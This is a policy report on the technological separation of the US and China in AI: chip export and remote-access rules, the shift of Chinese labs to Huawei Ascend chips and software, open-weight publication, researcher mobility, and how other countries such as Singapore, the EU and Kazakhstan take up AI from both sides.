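A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them in a Malaysian data centre, sending its training data there and copying the finished weights home. The Commerce Department had long held that remote use, including the use of rented chips, was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

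On 16 November 2026 the department changed its position. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later. Its main terms are:

- Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran.
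- A data centre that starts serving such companies after it has received its chips needs a licence too. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files regular reports.
- Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

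The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3, its main model of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP each, so its cluster was nearly three times the limit. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so a lab with 760 chips could repeat it, but it would take about five months. Newer and larger models need far more computing power, so the rule makes it hard to train a leading model on rented American chips without a licence. Running one is easier, because a few hundred of Nvidia's newer chips would fit under the limit, several times the 64 that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

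A lab could also rent from several companies and stay under the limit at each. Tang and Tran warned in February that renters might split a job across about ten clusters, so an effective limit would have to be ten times lower. The November rule partly addresses this by adding together data centres networked to share work, according to Morrison Foerster. Splitting a job among unrelated hosts works well for answering users' questions, since each answer is independent, but badly for training, because the chips must constantly exchange results.

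The exemption for recommendation systems helps ByteDance, which could keep using rented American chips to run TikTok's feed abroad. BIS reasoned that such systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as training advanced AI.

The rule may change. It is an interim rule, open to comments until 19 January 2027, and officials will decide licences case by case. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that BIS took the unusual step of announcing this. The rule also leaves open whether Chinese companies may rent chips inside the United States, which the Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House, would address. On the day it issued the rule, BIS also formally abolished its unused control on closed model weights.

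### Moving a model off Nvidia

Chips need software to run AI models. Programmers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta created, as a series of standard steps such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. For each step, the chip runs a small program called a kernel, which engineers have tuned for that type of chip. Nvidia has been building its library of kernels, part of a platform called CUDA, for nearly twenty years, so most AI software works first and best on Nvidia's chips.

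Huawei makes China's main alternative, the Ascend chips, and has built a counterpart to each part of Nvidia's software.

| Job | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running kernels on the chip | CUDA | CANN |
| Passing data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Writing and training a model | PyTorch | PyTorch with a Huawei adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Serving a model to users | vLLM | vLLM with a Huawei plug-in, or DeepSeek's DeepInfer |

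The lower two rows show that Chinese developers still work directly with much of the same software as American developers. Huawei's adapter lets them keep their PyTorch code by translating each step into a call to Huawei's kernels.

Translating Nvidia code for Huawei's Ascend chips is not always enough. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) presents a model that reads and generates images, and records the changes needed to train and serve it entirely on Ascend chips. One added line of code redirected every request for an Nvidia chip to an Ascend one, so those parts did not need rewriting. Other differences took more work, because some of the steps the team needed were not available on Ascend, Huawei's combined kernels expected their inputs in a different form, and each chip had less memory. Memory was the tightest limit, so the team had to reorganise how the model stored its intermediate results before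 it could train on long inputs.

Serving a model has a similar problem. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, describes the company's plug-in for vLLM as a separate and fast-changing body of code that replaces large parts of the original. The plug-in has only some of the features available to Nvidia users, and these vary by version. A company with good engineers can cope with this, as DeepSeek did. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its own models on Ascend, so smaller companies can now start from code that already works (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-run Global Times).

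A model's weights don't have to change, because they give nearly the same answers on any chip with suitable kernels. The Ohio insurer could therefore run a model trained on Ascend chips on its usual server in Virginia, so the two countries could use different chips and still share models. Sharing could become harder if Chinese labs designed their models so closely around Ascend that they ran slowly on other chips. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has already taken a step in that direction.

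### Leading models without Nvidia

China Telecom redesigned the architecture of its Xing4.1-Preview model to suit Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). It trained the model on 8,192 of these chips with MindSpore, without Nvidia hardware or CUDA (Faisal, *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, 2026). On paper, that cluster had about three times the computing power of the one DeepSeek used for V3. The model has 285 billion parameters, and China Telecom published the weights in November.

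A more impressive case came from Meituan, a food delivery company. Its LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Meituan says it made the model without Nvidia hardware. LongCat-2.0 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several programming tests, according to *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anyone can check how good the model is, because Meituan published its weights. The weights don't show which chips were used to train it, so the evidence for that comes from Meituan itself. Meituan's claim about the hardware is credible because other teams have done similar things. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models that had been trained on Chinese chips by June and reports that more labs were trying to use these chips for the early stages of training.

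The early stages matter because they need the most computing power, but headlines do not always distinguish them from later ones. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a team led by Huawei had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 Ascend chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was post-training, which adjusts an existing model, so it shows that the chips can handle a model of that size but not that DeepSeek could have built it on them. Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were still struggling to train them.

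Once a lab has many users, running models also makes up most of its computing work, and Chinese chips already do a lot of it. For example, the software company iFlytek serves its Spark-X2.6 model from a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026).

The remaining shortage is mainly one of quantity. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, as Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. MiniMax had redesigned the model to do far fewer calculations, which Yan said made it 55 times more efficient than two months earlier. Chip shortages can clearly push a lab to use less computing power, but Yan's score suggests that he would have preferred to have more chips.

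### Would Chinese chips mean closed Chinese models?

Some people expect China's independence in hardware to reduce integration in AI models too. As long as China needs American chips, Beijing has a reason not to provoke Washington by withholding its models. Once Huawei can supply everyone, Beijing could stop the release of new weights at little risk. Tang and Tran similarly warn that extra American conditions may shorten the period in which the two sides depend on each other.

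A competing explanation is that the labs keep their models open because they are short of chips, which is also one of their reasons for letting others host the models.

Both explanations predict fewer open models in a China with plenty of its own chips. Their predictions differ for a China that has mostly stopped relying on American chips but is still short of computing power, which is roughly its position at the end of 2026. If dependence on American hardware kept models open, Beijing should by now be closing them. Instead, in October, while it was turning away H200s, it issued draft export rules that would automatically license the publication of weights. Meituan, China Telecom and iFlytek all published the models that they built or ran on Chinese chips. These companies may have wanted to advertise Chinese hardware, so they are not a random sample, but their behaviour still counts against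 the idea that independence from American chips is enough to make China close its models.

Fear of retaliation was probably never very strong. The United States already bans the sale of the best chips to China, and China has refused many of the second-best, so neither has much left to threaten over finished chips. The United States could still hurt China by restricting the foreign machines that Chinese factories need to make chips, where China is further from independence.

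The chip shortage explanation fits the differences between companies better. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have American approval to buy H200s, keep their strongest models closed, while Moonshot and MiniMax are short of chips and publish theirs. But the big companies' ability to sell a closed model themselves may matter more than their chips. A shortage also cannot be the whole reason for publishing, since OpenAI and Nvidia have released open weights without one. If Huawei's chip output grows quickly, the most likely effect is that more Chinese labs will copy Alibaba and keep their top model for their own cloud, whatever Beijing decides.

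### Shared methods

Ideas have crossed the border much more freely than chips. Will Knight of the magazine Wired examined 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found that 141 of them (2.7%) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The year before, it was 134 of 4,497 (3.0%). These figures include only formal collaboration across the border, so they leave out, for example, a paper by two Chinese researchers who both work in California.

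Knight also looked for technology borrowed from the other country. The transformer, the basic model design that Google researchers published in 2017, appeared in 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Meta's Llama models appeared in 106. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors at American institutions. A mention may mean only that the authors compared their work with Qwen, but few American papers would have mentioned a Chinese model three years earlier.

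Training methods also move in both directions. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a technique for adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan and others had released in late 2024. DeepSeek introduced GRPO the same year. With GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the answers that scored above the group's average. American labs including the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle adopted it. Moonshot and the Allen Institute didn't need permission to use these methods because the inventors had described them publicly.

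*China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, published in 2024 by the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes an early fear among Chinese officials that American export controls might one day cover even open-source software such as PyTorch. Beijing responded by supporting MindSpore and other Chinese substitutes. Washington has not restricted PyTorch, and most Chinese labs still use it, but MindSpore would give them an alternative if it were restricted.

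### Chinese researchers in American labs

American AI relies heavily on people who grew up in China. Seven of the first 11 recruits Meta announced for its superintelligence lab in June 2025 were born there. Most such researchers have stayed in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at one.

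That result covers people who already had careers in the United States, so it is weak evidence about the next generation. American universities had 265,919 students from China across all subjects in 2024–25, 4% fewer than the year before and more than a quarter below the 2019–20 peak. China can also train its own researchers. A 2025 Stanford study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had only ever studied and worked in China.

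Some experienced researchers return to China. Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Politics can also lead researchers to change employers within the United States. A Chinese physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that year wrote that one reason was Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation.

Both governments have made travel harder. American visa problems were one reason NeurIPS held part of its 2025 conference in Mexico City. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, according to news reports, some AI specialists in China needed official approval to travel abroad. Researchers who cannot travel can still read papers and download code, so the immediate loss is small. The greater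 loss is of knowledge that people rarely write down, such as which experiments failed, and of jobs that researchers would have taken in another country.

### The pace of separation

The two countries are separating fastest in finished chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. Nvidia regained some of that business with its H200 chip for a few months in 2026, then stopped shipping it. Chinese companies will keep using the American chips they already own, and smuggled ones, for some years.

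Rented chips are the next area to separate, and the February 2027 deadline will give the first indication of how many licences Washington intends to grant. Software is separating over years, starting with the lower layers. CANN is replacing CUDA in Chinese data centres, while both countries still use PyTorch and vLLM. Fewer Chinese students are arriving in the United States each year, but this will affect American labs only gradually, as the people they hired a decade ago retire or leave. Published methods have hardly separated, because labs in each country still benefit from reading the other's papers.

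## AI use in the rest of the world

Nearly four fifths of the world's people live in neither China nor the United States, and most of them can use technology from both. If they use a mix of Chinese and American AI, the world will have something like one AI market, but if their governments each choose one country's AI, there will be two blocs.

On the earlier internet, Google led search almost everywhere outside China, and the main exceptions, such as Yandex in Russia and Naver in South Korea, were local companies. Chinese companies tried to compete abroad and mostly failed. Baidu ran a search engine in Japan from 2008 to 2015 but won few users. Tencent advertised WeChat worldwide in 2013 with the footballer Lionel Messi, but in most countries people's friends already used WhatsApp or a local app. TikTok was the first Chinese social network to win a mass audience on every continent, but India,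 one of its largest markets, banned it in 2020 after a deadly clash on the Chinese border.

### Visits to chatbots in 135 countries

The most detailed comparison of countries is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND. It estimates monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and 13 Chinese AI services from April 2024 to August 2025, using data from Similarweb, a company that infers web traffic from a large sample of devices.

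Visits to Chinese AI services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Their share of total visits rose from 3% to 13% over those two months. In the first eight months of 2025, their share was above 10% in 30 countries and above 20% in 11, though these counts probably include China and Hong Kong, where Chinese services were already popular. The share rose from 5.1% in 2024 to 35.3% in 2025 in Yemen, and from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States.

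By August the Chinese share had fallen to about 6%, or roughly 500 million visits in a market that had grown to 8.2 billion. R1 was front-page news for weeks, so many of February's visitors were probably just curious. But 6% is still twice the share before R1, and the share rose in all 135 countries.

Wang and Siler-Evans considered three explanations for the pattern and rejected them all, on uneven evidence. Chinese companies charged a sixth to a quarter of American prices for API access, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so few visitors to these websites would have noticed. That is convincing for the public but is weak evidence about companies, which pay by the token. They also compared the number of languages each developer said it supported. Qwen3 listed 119 and Google's Gemini 111, so the Chinese models had largely caught up, although these counts don't measure how well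 the models use each language.

To study diplomacy, they collected 401 Chinese and 304 American announcements about AI cooperation from embassy websites. They doubt that embassy events change which chatbot people use. That seems sensible, but they do not report whether countries that received more Chinese announcements used Chinese chatbots more.

Their explanation is that R1 was good enough to be worth trying and that switching was easy. They also found that after R1's release the Chinese share was higher in poorer countries, even after allowing for each country's political freedom and earlier use. But the relationship is weak. With a correlation of −0.25, income accounts for only about 6% of the variation in that share between countries.

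Website visits don't include use through phone apps, API requests or downloaded models. Leaving out downloaded models matters most, since most of the downloadable models behind these services are Chinese. A hospital in Nairobi that ran Qwen on its own server would not appear in the data. The 6% therefore probably understates Chinese models' share of all AI use, by an unknown amount.

### Where American companies don't sell

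Microsoft published newer estimates by country in January 2026, for DeepSeek alone. DeepSeek's estimated share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, and between 11% and 14% in Ethiopia, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and relied partly on data from its own products, so the exact figures are uncertain.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of the first four countries. Wang and Siler-Evans treat political ties to China as a secondary reason for using Chinese models, and Russia has such ties. But a Russian student may use DeepSeek simply because it works without a VPN. In those countries, American sanctions and company policies have helped create a Chinese bloc.

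Other recent measures are larger but do not break down use by country. The figure in Shah (2025), *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, covers only OpenRouter, and use inside China is far larger. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute, cites a Chinese official who put daily use of Chinese models at about 140 trillion tokens in March. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion in a whole week that November.

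### What each government offers

President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI export programme in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications for fields such as health or farming. The government promises the groups it chooses diplomatic help and access to federal loans and guarantees. A country that buys a package gets technology that works together from the start, and probably the best models available. But it also risks the US government switching something off, as it did for three weeks with Fable 5.

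Alongside the packages, the State Department runs Pax Silica, a coalition for securing supplies of minerals, chips and computing power. According to ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that a separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories, who committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much it had spent.

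China mainly offers other countries open-weight models. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi presented these models as a more accessible choice for countries that cannot afford closed ones. China and 28 other countries also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) there, and it will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purposes are to cooperate on rules for AI and narrow the technological gap between countries.

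A JPMorganChase paper says the United States is betting that the strongest models will bring a lasting advantage, while China is betting that the most widely used ones will. Both approaches have a weakness as diplomacy. American packages are expensive and come with conditions. Chinese weights are free even to countries that ignore WAICO, so Beijing has little to withhold. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), another RAND study, recommends that Washington compete with Chinese open models by supporting American ones and encouraging companies to use permissive licences.

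### Was Singapore told to choose?

Singapore was one of the seven original signatories of Pax Silica, and it does a lot of business with China. A September 2026 commentary in Caixin Global argues that Washington changed the terms after Singapore joined. It says the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that membership did not mean choosing between the United States and China, but that Singapore received a letter in August instructing it to choose.

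The second part claims more than the public evidence supports. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that Reuters had seen only an undated draft and could not establish when the State Department meant to send it or whether the text would change. The draft, addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, stated that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that Pax Silica could not be combined with initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it.

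Singapore's government has not confirmed receiving any such letter. Its digital ministry told parliament on 9 September that China had invited Singapore to join WAICO and that it would consider the invitation alongside its other cooperation with China and on AI (MDDI, 2026). The ministry did not mention an American letter or a deadline in that answer, but Singapore may have had diplomatic reasons to keep quiet, so the claim could still be true.

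The draft was a change of tone. In January the same ministry had stressed to parliament that the Pax Silica declaration was non-binding (MDDI 2026), and in June Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called the initiative "very flexible" in an interview carried by Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). But the passages Reuters quoted are about joining organisations and include no instruction to stop using Qwen. The commentary makes a good argument that banning Chinese models would hollow out Singapore's economy and could not be enforced, but Washington does not appear to have demanded a ban.

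Singapore has since kept working with Washington while looking for other options. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a United Nations convention on AI safety, which would give small countries rules that neither the United States nor China had written alone (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). On 15 November Singapore signed a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco. The next day the US Commerce Department published its rule requiring licences for advanced chips shipped to Singapore, so Singapore got much the same treatment as Malaysia despite being a founding member of Pax Silica.

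### The European Union and Kazakhstan

The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Caixin Global reports that the EU proposed a technology package that month to reduce its dependence on outsiders. The EU has more to bargain with than Singapore because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. But *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its position.

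BOFIT cites media reports that several European companies, including Germany's Siemens, have been experimenting with Chinese open-weight models in their own systems, even though European countries have joined the American coalition. European regulators have been much stricter with Chinese apps than with these models. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. In June, Berlin's authority asked Apple and Google to remove it from their German app stores because of what happens to users' data in China, a problem that downloaded models avoid.

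Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on the same day as the EU and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Reuters knew of no other country in both, and the draft letter seems to have been partly a response to Kazakhstan's dual membership. Kazakhstan has a good reason to stay in each, since Washington wants its critical minerals and can offer investment and chips, while China is its neighbour and one of its largest trading partners. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) quotes the political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, who expects Kazakhstan to keep cooperating with China on AI, though much depends on how far Washington is prepared to go.

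Kazakhstan's international memberships do not determine which AI models it uses. Its best-known national language model, KazLLM, is a version of Meta's Llama that a university institute trained further on Kazakh text and released in December 2024. The institute did not need permission from the US or Chinese government to build it, and it could build the next version on Alibaba's Qwen.

### One market, two blocs or many national models

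Companies that can get both American and Chinese models commonly use both already, choosing by price and task. For example, a company can use Claude for difficult programming and Qwen for sorting invoices. The general public mostly uses American services, which had about 93% of visits in the RAND study. Most people use one chatbot, usually ChatGPT.

Separate blocs are much more likely in chips than in models, because governments can trace shipments. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules. Days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, and the minister's office withdrew the statement the next day. No government has dropped a downloaded model that fast. The Caixin Global commentary predicts that hardware will divide while models keep crossing the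 border, and calls this the worst of both arrangements, because everyone pays for duplicate infrastructure without getting the security they wanted.

Washington could try to extend a chip bloc to AI models by licensing Nvidia chips only to data centres that refuse to host Chinese models. Its November rule restricts a data centre's Chinese customers but not the models it hosts, so a Malaysian data centre may still run Kimi K3 for Malaysian customers. A condition on models would be hard to check, but large hosts would probably obey it.

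Countries can also build their own models, usually on another developer's weights. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION project, which makes models for South-East Asian languages, has used Llama, Google's Gemma and, since November 2025, Qwen. A university in the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to Pax Silica, built its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen and later replaced it with a version built on the university's own model. These projects make blocs harder to form, because a ministry that has adapted both Gemma and Qwen has less to fear from losing access to either.

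Those who adapt foreign models also depend on the original developers for the next release, which some governments dislike. In January 2026 South Korea dropped Naver from a state competition to build a national model after finding that Naver had used a component with weights from Qwen. Naver had the money and engineers to train its own, and the government wanted proof that Korea could do without foreign models. Few countries have the resources to meet that standard. Kazakhstan or Kenya would have to adapt a foreign model or have none that works well in its own languages.

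Over the next few years, the most likely result is therefore a mixed market for models and a divided market for chips. Consumer chatbots would remain mostly American, except in China and the countries that American companies do not serve. Washington could change this by imposing a loyalty test on countries that rely on American chips. A Chinese decision to stop publishing models could also change it, leaving SEA-LION and similar projects to build on Gemma or whatever other open models remained.
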